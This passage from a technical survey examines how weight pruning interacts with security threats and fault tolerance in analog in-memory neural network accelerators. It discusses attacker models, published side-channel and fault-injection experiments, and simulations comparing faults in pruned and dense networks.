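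Designers can combine several of these methods with pruning, but the savings overlap. If an ADC is already matched to the sums that actually occur, removing weights frees fewer bits than the sparsity rule predicts. Skipping a crossbar when its inputs are zero eliminates conversions that pruning would otherwise have made more energy-efficient. A fair estimate of pruning's contribution would start from an unpruned accelerator that already uses these methods, but Ibrayev and colleagues' baseline does not use them.

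## Who could attack an analog accelerator, and with what access

Analog accelerators and pruning both appeal most to designers of devices with little power to spare. These devices usually leave their maker's control, and a buyer, a thief or a repair shop can open them. Others may have had access in the factory or may gain it later through software. A threat model defines what an attacker wants, knows and can reach. Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems*, point out that research on memory devices often reports variability or noise without defining the attacker.

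### What attackers want

*Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2024) surveys attacks on neural network accelerators, most of them digital. It groups the harm under confidentiality (keeping weights and user data secret), integrity (giving correct results) and availability (answering requests at all). For an analog accelerator, these categories cover five attacker goals.

The easiest goal is to wreck accuracy, because the attacker only has to disturb enough of the computation, and any outputs can go wrong. Forcing a chosen error, such as making a camera miss one particular object, is harder because the other outputs have to stay correct. An attacker who can cause only a few faults usually needs to know which weights matter most to achieve either goal.

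A thief who steals the weights avoids the cost of training. *SoK*, a survey of model theft through hardware by Potluri and Koushanfar, cites an estimate of over $100 million for training GPT-4. A network for a small sensor costs far less to train, but its training data may be hard to collect. Some thieves want an exact copy, while others would accept a network that gives similar answers.

An attacker may also want a user's private data, such as a medical scan. Sometimes the network's output alone is sensitive because it reveals a diagnosis. The fifth goal is to raise energy use, which drains a battery and can cancel the savings from pruning.

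### What attackers know

Researchers classify attackers by how much they know about the system. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture and all its weights. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, for example the hardware's specifications but not the weights.

On analog hardware, "white-box" has two meanings. In *Survey of Security Issues in Memristor-Based Machine Learning Accelerators for RF Analysis* (2024), a white-box attacker can read the conductance of every cell. *Hardware-Aware Model Inversion in Memristive Spiking Neural Networks* (Sorrentino, Covi and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who has the trained weights but can't read the chip's conductances, which is more realistic for someone who has copied the network's file.

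An attacker may need only the weaker kind of white-box knowledge. Sorrentino and colleagues simulated an attack that reconstructs a typical image of a class from an unpruned network on resistive crossbars. The attack averages over many random versions of the hardware, so it doesn't depend on the exact conductances of one chip. For one handwritten digit, the reconstruction scored 0.360 for similarity to a real image, where 1 is a perfect match. The score was 0.368 for the same network in ordinary software, so the simulated hardware's imperfections gave almost no protection. Artificially shifting the thresholds at which neurons respond raised similarity by up to 51.8%, but an attacker may be unable to produce such shifts on a real chip.

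An attacker can sometimes gain white-box knowledge of a device by buying another unit of the same product and extracting its weights, if all units hold the same network. The memristor survey describes a similar hybrid attack, in which someone captures a radio device, recovers its weights and uses them to attack other devices remotely. The stolen weights wouldn't reveal the other chips' individual errors.

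Pruning gives an attacker more to learn about a network's structure but leaves fewer weights to steal. Encryption chips usually run a published algorithm, but networks differ in architecture, precision and sparsity pattern, as Lee and colleagues note. An attacker who starts with no knowledge has to work these out first. A million 8-bit weights take 8 million bits. If unstructured pruning sets 90% of them to zero, the surviving weights take 0.8 million bits, and recording their positions takes up to about 0.47 million more. The attacker then needs roughly 16% of the original information, rather than 10%. With structured pruning, the positions take very few bits.

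### Off-chip, on-chip and manufacturing attackers

Lee and colleagues divide attackers by how much of the hardware the owner can still trust. An off-chip attacker can reach the external memory and the wires that connect it to the accelerator, but not the accelerator itself. An on-chip attacker can observe or disturb the accelerator directly. A manufacturing attacker has altered the chip before the owner receives it, so the owner can't trust it even in normal use.

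Designers of protected digital accelerators often consider only the off-chip attacker. *SeDA* (2025), for example, treats everything inside the accelerator as secure and anything outside as open to reading and tampering. It excludes side channels, which are physical by-products of computation, such as power use, that reveal secret data. This off-chip threat model suits digital accelerators that keep most of their weights in external memory, analog designs that reload SRAM arrays from such memory, and photonic designs that fetch their weights electronically.

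The division fits less well when a device keeps its weights permanently in the array, because while running it needs no external weight memory that an off-chip attacker could read or corrupt. The weights must still enter the chip once. Because resistive cells vary, the programming circuit typically writes a cell, reads its conductance through a precise ADC and compares the result with the target. Anyone who can watch this process, for instance during factory testing, can copy the weights. Inputs and intermediate results may also travel off the chip.

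Non-volatile storage helps an on-chip attacker. Reading a chip's memory with fine probes requires removing the packaging, which usually means cutting the power. SRAM soon loses its contents, but non-volatile cells keep the weights without power. Arafin and Lu (2020), in *Security Challenges of Processing-In-Memory Systems*, warn that faults in non-volatile memory can also survive a restart and remain hidden until something triggers them.

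Sapui (2026), in *Physical Security of Emerging AI Hardware Accelerators*, demonstrated such lasting faults on real magnetic memory. Brief voltage disturbances during a write left wrong bits in a stored encryption key, and the errors lasted until the bits were rewritten. The experiment used ordinary digital data and no neural network, so it doesn't show that the same method works on an analog array. It does show a weakness in the common defence of repeating a computation, which can expose a passing error but gives the same wrong answer if it uses the same corrupted values.

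Whether an attack counts as "on-chip" or "off-chip" can also depend on the threat model. *Enabling Low-Cost Secure Computing on Untrusted In-Memory Architectures* (2025) treats the main processor as trusted and memory that computes as an untrusted external part. Tampering with a computing array is then an off-chip attack, while Lee and colleagues would call it on-chip if the array belongs to the accelerator.

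An attack's location alone also doesn't show whether the attacker has to be present. Lee and colleagues describe on-chip attacks in which remote users' circuits disturbed the common power supply of shared programmable chips. Sapui instead maps attacks by access and harm, with separate columns for training-time, remote, invasive and physical access. For pruned analog hardware, it is more useful to ask who the attacker is and which components that person can reach.

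### Five kinds of access

The table applies to devices that store weights in differential pairs, so pruned cells have the lowest conductance. The last column describes how pruning changes an attacker's access, not whether attacks succeed more often.

| Attacker | Knowledge needed | Equipment or access | Parts within reach | What pruning adds or removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier or factory insider | Circuit design for a hidden change; none of the weights for copying them during programming | Design files, production line or test port | All parts | Structured pruning removes cells that could be defective; unstructured pruning leaves them in place |
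| Person holding the device | Little for crude faults; the weights for chosen errors | From an oscilloscope to lasers and fine probes | Power supply, converters, analog cells and digital memory | Changes the currents, and so the power measurements; leaves fewer non-zero weights to steal |
| Co-tenant on a shared chip | Preferably the layout; not the victim's weights | A rented part of the chip | Neighbouring cells through heat, and possibly a shared power supply | Pruned cells may react less to heat; freed crossbars may go to other tenants |
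| Remote software | Weights and storage format for chosen errors | A program on the connected computer | Digital weight memory and perhaps the programming commands | Compressed storage adds position data that the program can corrupt |
| User who only sends inputs | None to begin with | Ordinary use of the service | No part directly; inputs set the row voltages | Removes no access; the outputs still allow copying |

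**Supplier or factory insider.** An insider can add a hardware Trojan, a hidden change to the circuit that causes harm when a rare event triggers it. On analog hardware, a Trojan could shift internal voltages until the circuit misreads its cells, or make an ADC's power use reveal the weights. Some Trojans add no components and only alter the electrical properties of existing transistors, so they are hard to find by inspection. A tester may also have access to a port that exposes a chip's internal state. Potluri and Koushanfar expect attacks through such ports mainly at outside testing companies or during testing in the field.

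In *ARMOR-IMC*, Chowdhury, Zand and Salehi (2026) assume a grey-box insider who manipulates production to cause defects, such as an insulating layer that is too thin. They simulated an unpruned digit classifier on analog magnetic memory. Its accuracy was 69% without faults, 66.25% when 5% of the stored bits were wrong, and 23.25% when 25% were wrong.

The simulation placed these errors at random, as if they were accidental. That is still a reasonable model of this insider, who acts before anyone has loaded a network and can't know which cells will hold important weights. An insider at the programming stage could instead target the weights that remain after pruning, because they can know which cells hold them.

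Attacks by a **person holding the device** vary widely in skill and cost. In *Late Breaking Results*, Wilhelmstätter, Stark and colleagues (2026) recovered private images from the measured power use of a 28-nanometre analog chip running an unpruned network. Their attacker needs access to the packaged chip's supply pins and a second sample of the chip, used to learn the matrix size and the order in which the chip processes bits. They used a 10-ohm resistor on each supply line, an amplifier and a fast oscilloscope. *Analog CiM Security Analysis*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, considers the same kind of access to a resistive accelerator and looks for the weights in the power use of its ADCs.

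Causing faults can also be simple. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment on a digital accelerator in which disturbing as few as 0.1% of clock cycles significantly reduced accuracy, and the attacker needed no knowledge of the network. To cause a specific error, the attacker has to know the weights, find the cells that hold them and hit those cells with a laser or a similar tool. Reading cells directly requires a laboratory that can open the package and probe or image the chip. The memristor survey discusses states as possible attackers of this kind, since armed forces may lose devices that identify radio signals.

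**Co-tenant on a shared chip.** *PHANTOM* (Bommana, Bishnoi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a tenant who heats a resistive accelerator to disturb a neighbour's network. The tenant controls some groups of crossbars and can't read or write the others. The four versions of the attack differ in what the provider checks, which determines whether the tenant can choose inputs, weights or both. The paper's model keeps the lowest conductance constant as the temperature rises, so it implies that heat would affect pruned cells least.

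A co-tenant could also interfere by writing to memory frequently. Writing a cell in resistive memory also applies a voltage to the remaining cells. *Attacking ReRAM-based Architectures using Repeated Writes*, by Joardar and Chakrabarty, describes an attack called WriteHammer that exploits this. The tenant would need permission to write very often. An inference accelerator rarely has to change its weights, so a provider could limit writing without much inconvenience to honest customers.

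**Remote software.** A program on the connected computer may be able to corrupt the digital copy of the weights before the accelerator loads them. One method, Rowhammer, repeatedly accesses rows of DRAM, a computer's usual main memory, until bits in neighbouring rows flip. Lee and colleagues cite a demonstration in which an attacker who knew the whole network flipped about 20 chosen bits within 100 seconds. A program that has taken over the operating system doesn't need Rowhammer, because it can read or change the data before the accelerator receives them.

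Some computing memories accept commands directly from ordinary programs. Arafin and Lu explain that a malicious program could use these commands to read the stored data, overwrite it or learn about it indirectly, for instance by requesting the largest value. A separate accelerator that only runs complete networks exposes far fewer commands.

Pruning can give this attacker an additional target. Compressed formats store the surviving weights and a separate list of their positions, so changing a bit in the list connects a correct weight to the wrong input or output. Lee and colleagues describe such an attack on pruned digital networks. A crossbar that keeps its pruned cells has no such list, because each cell's place determines its connections, but the memory from which the accelerator loads its weights may still contain one. After structured pruning, the device may also need a short table of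 the remaining rows and columns, and one wrong entry could misdirect a whole row.

**A user who only sends inputs** needs no special equipment. By collecting enough inputs and outputs, this user can train a copy of the network, whatever hardware it runs on. They can also send inputs designed to cause errors, or drain the battery with repeated requests. Inputs with few zeros use more power in the cells, but the user directly controls only the first layer's inputs. In simulations by Bommana and colleagues, setting these to their maximum caused no measurable heating, because the network's weights determined what reached the later layers. The stronger versions of their attack required control over the network.

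### Products on sale, sharing and real attacks

Analog accelerators are on the market but remain a niche. IEEE Spectrum describes analog techniques for small, low-power devices as competitive "if not yet commercially successful", in a market where digital chips are doing well. The known products differ in ways that affect who could attack them.

One is the EN100 from EnCharge AI, a Californian start-up. According to Mobility Engineering's *In-Memory Computing Chip Is a Processing Breakthrough for On-Device AI Applications* (2026), the company developed it with DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency. It comes as a small card for laptops and a larger one for workstations. It adds up electric charge on metal capacitors instead of current through resistive cells. In a presentation, EnCharge AI (2025) argued that current-based designs with flash, resistive or phase-change memory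 suffer from variation and noise, though the company has a commercial interest in this claim.

Simulations of drifting or overheated resistive cells are therefore weak evidence about the EN100. The measurements by Wilhelmstätter and colleagues are more relevant because their chip also adds up charge on capacitors. But it is a different chip, with its weights in SRAM, and a commercial product has many other circuits that could hide or change the signal.

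Mythic, an older company, stores weights in flash, a non-volatile memory. Its M1076 chip performs up to 25 trillion operations per second at 3 watts, and one card holds up to 16 of them, according to ITPro's *Mythic launches power-sipping AI chip*. TechInsights' *Encharge Recharges In-memory Compute* reported that Mythic later cut staff after having raised $165 million. The company has since chosen on-chip flash for its next generation, according to Microchip's *Mythic Selects memBrain Technology from SST*. Invasive reading and lasting faults matter most for devices of this type, because their weights are permanent.

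Sharing between tenants looks much less likely on these products. Mobility Engineering presents the EN100 as a way to run AI without the cloud, which suggests one owner per device. A 16-chip card could serve several customers, but a provider could give each one separate chips, leaving them fewer ways to interfere with each other. Bommana and colleagues base their case for shared analog accelerators on research proposals and the sharing of digital hardware, not on a product. For now, the person holding the device is a more realistic attacker than a co-tenant. A remote attack through software is also plausible, since a laptop runs many programs besides the one using the accelerator.

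The attacks on analog accelerators described here are laboratory tests or simulations, not real-world incidents. In 2026, Wilhelmstätter and colleagues reported what they call the first power analysis measured on a fabricated analog chip of this kind. Finished products can be much harder to attack, judging by attempts on commercial digital accelerators. Lee and colleagues describe one attack that recovered a working network by cooling the connected computer's memory and restarting it abnormally. This worked because the attackers knew the storage format. Another attack tried to recover weights from the power use of a commercial chip whose internal design was unknown, and didn't fully succeed even on very basic networks.

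These experiments can't show whether anyone has attacked an analog accelerator in use. The owner might not notice an attack, because measuring power leaves the outputs unchanged and a loss of accuracy can look like ordinary drift. *Understanding the Security Landscape of Embedded Non-Volatile Memories* (2025) also warns that a memory type may have no known attack of a given kind only because researchers have hardly studied that memory.

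## Why fewer weights can make faults more or less harmful

The harm a faulty weight does depends on how much the fault changes its value and how sensitive the network is to that weight. Pruning makes the network depend on fewer weights, so each fault can do more harm. Pruning can also reduce the harm by removing cells that might fail, and theory alone doesn't determine which effect is larger.

### What pruning removes

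Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. If a fault changes one weight by Δw, the loss changes by approximately

ΔL ≈ gΔw + ½h(Δw)²

Here g is the gradient, or the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and h is the curvature, or how quickly that slope changes. The approximation is reliable only for small changes in the weight.

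In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla used this formula to choose which weights to prune. At the end of training the loss is close to a minimum, so the gradient is close to zero and the first term is negligible. Removing a weight w changes it by −w, which raises the loss by about ½hw². If two weights have the same curvature h, removing one of 0.1 raises the loss about 1/81 as much as removing one of 0.9, which is the usual justification for magnitude pruning.

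In a differential pair, a stuck-off fault also sets a weight to roughly zero, so the same formula estimates its harm. Magnitude pruning therefore tends to remove weights where a stuck-off fault would have done little damage. Suppose a network has ten weights of 0.9 and ninety of 0.1, all with the same curvature. Pruning the ninety small weights makes the average harm of a stuck-off fault nine times as high, although no single weight has become more important.

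Segee and Carter (1991), in *Fault Tolerance of Pruned Multilayer Networks*, found something similar in software. They trained a network with 180 weights to compute the sine function, and pruned an identical copy to 62 weights during training. They then set each weight to zero in turn. The 62 remaining weights matched the larger weights of the unpruned network almost one to one, and losing one of them did only slightly more harm than losing its match. The unpruned network was already fragile, since losing any one of several weights caused an error at least as large as the typical size of the sine. Its extra weights gave no protection because they contributed little to the output.

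Retraining can change this. It adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the removed ones, so they may grow or the network may become more sensitive to them. Le Cun and colleagues deleted 60% of the 2,578 adjustable weights in a digit recogniser, and after retraining its error was almost the same as before. This shows that the remaining weights can compensate, but not that the network tolerates further faults as well as it did before pruning.

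Retraining also returns the gradients to zero only for the remaining weights. The pruned weights stay at zero even if another value would be better, so their gradients may be large. A stuck-on fault in a pruned cell can then affect the loss through both terms of the formula.

The formula becomes less accurate as faults accumulate. Le Cun and colleagues could predict the effect of deleting up to about 30% of the weights by adding up the effects of deleting each one. Beyond that, the actual loss was higher than predicted, partly because the weights' effects depend on each other. *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (Hassibi and Stork, 1992) takes these interactions into account and reports that simpler methods, including magnitude pruning, "often remove the wrong weights", so the weights that survive pruning are not always important.

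Small weights can also be dangerous targets. Lu and colleagues found that many of the weights most sensitive to bit flips in their simulated photonic accelerator were small. Flipping the leading bit changes a weight so much that a weight can be very harmful to enlarge even if removing it would do almost no harm. The formula is also only a rough guide for such a large change.

### One column with and without pruning

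In a column of 128 cells that all store the same weight and receive the same input, each cell contributes 0.8% of the signal. After 75% pruning, each of the 32 remaining cells contributes 3.1%. For simplicity, this example assumes that the remaining cells are fully on and the pruned cells pass no current.

If each cell has a 1% chance of being stuck off, both columns lose 1% of their signal on average. However, the loss varies more between pruned columns. When each of n cells fails independently with probability p, the standard deviation of the lost share is

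√(p(1 − p)/n)

If each cell independently has a 1% chance of being faulty, the standard deviation of the share of signal lost is 0.9% for a dense column of 128 cells and 1.8% for a column pruned to 32. Nearly three-quarters of pruned columns have no faulty surviving cell, but the rest lose at least 3.1% of their signal. Only 28% of dense columns have no fault, but a single fault removes only 0.8% of a dense column's signal.

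The table compares the dense column with two versions of the pruned one. All figures are shares of the column's correct signal.

| Fault | Dense column | Pruned cells kept | Pruned cells removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each cell has a 1% chance of being stuck off | 1% lost on average (standard deviation 0.9%) | 1% lost on average (standard deviation 1.8%) | 1% lost on average (standard deviation 1.8%) |
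| Three random cells are stuck off | 2.3% lost | 2.3% lost on average | 9.4% lost |
| An attacker disables three chosen cells | 2.3% lost | 9.4% lost | 9.4% lost |
| Each cell has a 1% chance of being stuck on | No effect | 3% added on average | No effect |

The false signal in the last row comes from the 96 pruned cells. On average, about one of them sticks on and adds as much current as a surviving weight. The surviving cells are unaffected by stuck-on faults only because they are already fully on. If they were at half the maximum conductance, the pruned cells would add a false signal of about 6%.

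Assuming equal weights overstates the harm from pruning. Suppose instead that the dense column has 32 weights of 1 and 96 weights of 0.1, and that pruning removes the small ones. The standard deviation then rises only from 1.4% to 1.8%, and the loss from three chosen cells only from 7.2% to 9.4%. *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology* (2026) also predicts that the effect of lost connections depends on how evenly a network spreads its weights.

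The example also leaves out differential pairs. With pairs, the 96 pruned weights would occupy 192 cells, and a stuck-on fault could add to or subtract from the signal. The false signal would average zero, but its standard deviation would be about 4%. Retraining could also change the surviving weights, and later layers can dampen or amplify an error, so a 9.4% loss of signal doesn't mean a 9.4-point loss of accuracy.

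### Distinctions that affect the results

An experiment's result can depend on whether its faults are random or chosen. When the pruned cells were kept, three random stuck-off faults did no more harm on average to the pruned column than to the dense one, while three chosen faults did four times as much harm to the pruned column.

The balance of **stuck-off and stuck-on faults** matters because only stuck-off faults are harmless in a pruned cell. Yuan, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Improving DNN Fault Tolerance using Weight Pruning and Differential Crossbar Mapping*, express the expected share of wrong weights on a resistive crossbar as

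P<sub>off</sub>(1 − R) + P<sub>on</sub>

where P<sub>off</sub> and P<sub>on</sub> are the probabilities of the two faults and R is the sparsity. If all faults were stuck-off, 75% sparsity would cut the share of wrong weights by three-quarters. But Yuan and colleagues use an earlier defect model in which stuck-on faults are 5.2 times as common, and in that case the share falls by only 12%. The formula also counts wrong weights without considering how much each one matters.

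To deal with stuck-on faults, Yuan and colleagues propose a differential pair that represents zero with two fully on cells. A stuck-on fault then leaves a pruned weight at zero, while a stuck-off fault makes it nonzero. The design needs no extra cells, but every pruned pair draws the maximum current, so pruning would increase the cells' energy use.

Researchers can count faults per surviving weight or per physical cell. Ten stuck-off faults among the 32 surviving cells remove 31% of the signal. Ten spread randomly over all 128 cells hit 2.5 surviving cells on average and remove 7.8% of the signal, the same as in the dense column. In this example, pruning therefore looks four times as harmful if an experiment puts the same number of faults into the non-zero weights of both networks.

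Using the same percentage of faulty weights avoids this problem, but only for stuck-off faults. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) set a given percentage of a small digit classifier's remaining weights to zero. They expected pruning to make the network more sensitive to faults but found no significant increase. Their software simulation did not model an analog circuit or stuck-on faults, so it left out the errors that pruned cells could add.

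Finally, the hardware may keep or remove the pruned cells. If it keeps them, random stuck-off faults can occur in them harmlessly, but the cells can also stick on. Removing them prevents both. If manufacturing defects are proportional to the number of cells, there will be fewer of them after removal, but if the number of faults is fixed, every fault will hit a surviving weight.

### Theoretical results on redundancy

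The column example is a simple case of a more general result. In *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019) analyse neurons that fail at random, with probability p, and output zero when they do. The variance of the error is about p/n if the network's output is the average of n equal neurons, but about p if the output depends on a single neuron, no matter how many idle neurons the network has.

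They prove that the variance also falls in proportion to a layer's width in networks with several layers. The proof assumes that failures are rare (about one in a thousand at most), that each layer has at least about 100 neurons, and that neighbouring neurons compute similar things. Pruning may undermine the last assumption, since neurons that duplicate each other are obvious candidates for removal. A layer with too few neurons can also become a single point of failure, so pruning one layer heavily is riskier than spreading the same pruning over several.

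Designers can add redundancy back after pruning. *A Controlled Diagnostic Study of Hardware-Induced Distortions in Hardware-Aware Training* (2026) considers a weight stored as the average of r copies. The error from stuck cells is proportional to √(p(1 − p)/r), so four copies halve it. In the column example, four copies of each of the 32 surviving weights would need 128 cells, and disabling three chosen cells would again remove only 2.3% of the signal. The copies would have to receive the same inputs as the originals, so they couldn't simply replace the pruned cells in the same column. They would also use some or all of the energy that pruning saved.

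These results concern random faults. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, calculate how many failures a network can tolerate when an attacker chooses the worst ones. For a network with one layer of neurons before the output, the limit is

(ε − ε′)/w<sub>max</sub>

Here ε is the largest acceptable error, ε′ is the error of the intact network, and w<sub>max</sub> is the largest weight between a neuron and the output. If ε is 0.10, ε′ is 0.04 and w<sub>max</sub> is 0.02, the network tolerates three failed neurons.

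The number of neurons doesn't appear in the formula, so removing small weights doesn't by itself lower the limit. The limit falls if the pruned network is less accurate or if retraining increases the largest weight. If that weight grew to 0.03 in the example, the network would tolerate only two failures. A network with the minimum number of neurons for its task can't tolerate any failures.

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui extend their analysis to deeper networks and to faulty individual weights. In a deeper network, every neuron in a later layer can pass on an error, so narrowing those layers can reduce the worst-case error if the weights don't grow. They also show that no network can tolerate even one faulty neuron that can send arbitrarily large values. A crossbar cell has a maximum conductance, which limits the damage from a single stuck-on fault.

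Exact guarantees are hard to calculate for real networks. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that estimating the average error to a fixed precision is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every network. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) examines how hard it is to check a network against errors in its stored weights, and notes that a faulty weight causes an error everywhere the network uses it. In an image network, one stuck cell therefore affects every position where its filter is applied.

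### How pruning can reduce harm

A smaller network performs fewer operations, so random faults have fewer chances to occur. In *Exploring the Trade-Off Between Structured Pruning and Fault Tolerance*, Vinck, Jonckers and colleagues (2026) simulated bit flips caused by radiation in a digital accelerator. They removed up to 80% of the channels from two image classifiers. Pruning made each bit flip more likely to change the answer, but the smallest networks needed less than a fifth of the original operations, so fewer flips occurred. The calculated failure rate stayed about the same for one classifier and fell slightly for the other.

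This benefit carries over only partly to a crossbar, where permanent defects depend on the number of cells rather than the number of operations. Only structured pruning reduces the number of cells. A lower rate of accidental faults also doesn't limit an attacker who decides when to cause faults and how many to cause.

Pruned cells can also reduce errors from wire resistance. Cells with low conductance draw less current, so less voltage is lost along the wires and other cells receive closer to their intended voltages. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use this effect in two remedies for pruned networks, grouping columns with small weights together and capping the largest weights during training. But structured pruning removes the low-conductance cells that would provide this benefit, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that the few remaining weights are crucial to the network.

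Fewer weights can help when faults tend to push the output in the same direction. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026), a theoretical analysis of errors in stored weights, finds that such errors grow faster than the signal as a layer gets wider. If positive and negative contributions partly cancel, the typical signal grows with the square root of the number of weights, while errors in the same direction grow in direct proportion to that number. Going from 32 weights to 128 would then double the signal but quadruple the error. The column example doesn't show this because all its contributions have the same sign.

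Pruning may also make a network more accurate before any faults occur. A network with too many weights for its training data can learn accidental details of the examples. Le Cun and colleagues' digit recogniser became slightly more accurate after pruning. In El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's formula, a network with a smaller initial error can tolerate more faults. However, El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite evidence that networks that perform well on new data aren't always fault-tolerant.

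## Simulations of random faults and circuit errors in pruned networks

Random faults and circuit errors do more harm to pruned networks in some simulations and less in others. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how many weights remain and what kind of error the researchers simulate. None of the studies below measured the accuracy of a pruned network on an analog chip.

### Wire resistance and device variation

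In 2022, Bhattacharjee and colleagues published early evidence that structured pruning makes circuit errors more harmful. Before training, they chose which parts of the image classifiers VGG11 and VGG16 to remove, so they trained each pruned network only once. In ordinary software, the pruned networks were nearly as accurate as the unpruned ones. In their simulation, they then divided the weights among square crossbars with 16, 32 or 64 rows and altered each conductance to reflect wire resistance and random differences between devices.

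On 64×64 crossbars, the accuracy of the unpruned VGG11 on CIFAR-10 fell by about 21%. With pruning set to 80%, it fell by about 39% after removing channels and filters, 24% after removing column-length pieces and 30% after removing row-length pieces. Larger crossbars reduced accuracy with and without pruning. Removing only 50% of the channels and filters made the loss smaller.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that errors do more damage in pruned networks because the few remaining weights are crucial. Their results partly fit this. Removing 80% of the channels and filters leaves only about 5% of the weights in a typical layer, compared with 20% for the other two methods, and the network pruned this way lost the most accuracy. But the other two methods leave similar numbers of weights and differ by six points, so the number of weights can't fully explain the losses.

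VGG16 followed the same pattern on the two smaller crossbar sizes. But on 64×64 crossbars, the network with channels and filters pruned was more accurate than the unpruned one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measure circuit error as the fraction of a column's current that is lost, so a column that carries 9 microamperes instead of 10 has an error of 0.1. They found that going from 32×32 to 64×64 crossbars raised the average error faster in the unpruned network, and they attribute this to its larger number of crossbars. This explanation is incomplete, because having more crossbars doesn't obviously make the error in each one grow faster.

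They also tested two remedies, both of which increase the share of cells with low conductance and so reduce the voltage lost along the wires. The first scores each column by the average size and the spread of its weights, then places low-scoring columns in the middle of the matrix and high-scoring ones near the edges, so that some crossbars contain mostly small weights. It needs no further training, and it improved the accuracy of the pruned VGG11 by about 9% on 64×64 crossbars and that of the pruned VGG16 by about 6% on 32×32 crossbars.

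The second remedy caps the size of the weights and trains the network for two more passes through the data. With this cap, the pruned VGG11 was about 6% more accurate than the unpruned network on 64×64 crossbars. However, the unpruned network had no cap and might have improved with one too, so the comparison doesn't show that pruning itself made the network more robust.

Later work supports the idea behind both remedies. *Are SNNs Truly Energy-efficient?* (2023) simulated spiking networks, whose neurons exchange brief pulses, on resistive crossbars. Storing the weights so that more cells had high resistance improved accuracy by 40.13%, without removing any weights. Another approach kept the weights unchanged and recalibrated the layers that normalize the network's intermediate results, using training images run on the simulated crossbars. This reduced the accuracy loss from circuit errors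 to 1.22%. The large losses in the 2022 simulations may therefore have been partly avoidable, with or without pruning.

### Training with simulated errors

Huai, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMP*, compared pruned and unpruned networks that had both learned to tolerate errors. During training, their simulator repeatedly adds programming errors to the weights, so the network settles on weights that still work when the cells are slightly wrong. It multiplies each cell's intended resistance r by a random factor:

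r′ = e<sup>θ</sup>r

Here θ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation ε. When ε is 0.1, a typical cell is off by about 10%. When ε is 0.5, a typical cell can be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.6.

The pruning removes groups of filters and then whole crossbars, so no pruned cells remain. The table shows the accuracy of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In the last two columns, about 11% of the cells are also stuck.

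| LeNet-5 | No errors | Stuck cells, ε = 0.1 | Stuck cells, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 99.09% | 99.15% | 98.90% |
| 94.89% pruned | 98.90% | 98.60% | 97.31% |

With the larger programming errors, the pruned network lost 1.59 percentage points and the unpruned one lost 0.19. Huai and colleagues attribute the difference to the unpruned network's spare weights. Training can push most of them close to zero, where their cells add little error to a column. The unpruned network thus seems to have benefited from having many near-zero weights in the crossbar, which unstructured pruning also produces.

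In a separate test with ε at 0.8, training with errors raised the pruned network's average accuracy from 90.54% to 96.54%. Huai and colleagues also trained a VGG-16 with 88.25% of its weights removed. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.71% without errors and 93.20% with ε at 0.1. Adding stuck cells lowered it to 91.09%. These losses are far smaller than those in the 2022 simulations, but the error model leaves out wire resistance. The study also lacks an unpruned VGG-16 with the same errors for comparison, so the evidence about pruning itself comes from LeNet-5, which has an easy task.

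The height of the crossbar matters here too. An ADC rounds each column's sum to a whole number, so it can remove small errors. Huai and colleagues calculate the average error of a column with H cells as

0.75H(e<sup>ε²/2</sup> − 1)

The ADC rounds the average error to zero if it is below 0.5. If each cell stores a value from 0 to 3 and each input is 0 or 1, with all values equally likely, this allows 133 rows when ε is 0.1 and 33 when ε is 0.2.

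The calculation is too optimistic because the errors in individual columns vary around this average. In a column of 128 cells with ε at 0.1, the standard deviation would be about 1.5 units, so most sums would still be wrong after rounding. If only a quarter as many cells contributed, the standard deviation would be half as large, although the signal would also be weaker.

### Stuck-off faults

Pruning looks better in simulations where the only faults are cells stuck off. Yuan and colleagues pruned individual weights in ResNet-18, at sparsities up to 90%, and simulated stuck-off faults at a rate of 1.6%, averaging each result over 100 runs. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy loss from the faults shrank as sparsity rose to 60%, then grew at higher sparsities.

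Yuan and colleagues explain this by two competing effects. Pruning reduces the number of harmful faults, but each one does more damage. At 60% sparsity, only 40% of the faults hit surviving weights, so pruning helps unless each harmful fault does at least 2.5 times as much damage as an average fault in the unpruned network. Beyond 60%, the damage per harmful fault grew faster than the number of harmful faults fell. Pruning helped more at higher fault rates, when more faults could land on zeros.

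Dangarikar and Merkel found that pruning had no significant effect in either direction. They trained a network with three convolutional layers on MNIST and removed up to 80% of its weights, starting with the smallest. After retraining, they set growing shares of the surviving weights to zero. They ran each software simulation five times, and the table gives the average accuracy and its standard deviation.

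| Pruning | No faults | 40% of surviving weights faulty | 80% of surviving weights faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.35% ± 0.16 | 70.41% ± 31.10 | 11.80% ± 0.39 |
| 20% | 98.35% ± 0.12 | 80.89% ± 13.83 | 12.20% ± 1.64 |
| 40% | 98.32% ± 0.15 | 93.60% ± 1.36 | 12.81% ± 2.01 |
| 60% | 98.39% ± 0.18 | 89.10% ± 7.02 | 11.42% ± 0.13 |
| 80% | 98.33% ± 0.19 | 72.36% ± 16.96 | 12.54% ± 2.11 |

With 80% of the remaining weights faulty, every network did little better than guessing. At 40%, the results depended heavily on which weights failed. With so much variation and only five runs, the unpruned network and the one with 80% pruning would have to differ by nearly 40 points for the difference to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. A fault rate of 40% is also extreme compared with the 1.6% in Yuan and colleagues' test.

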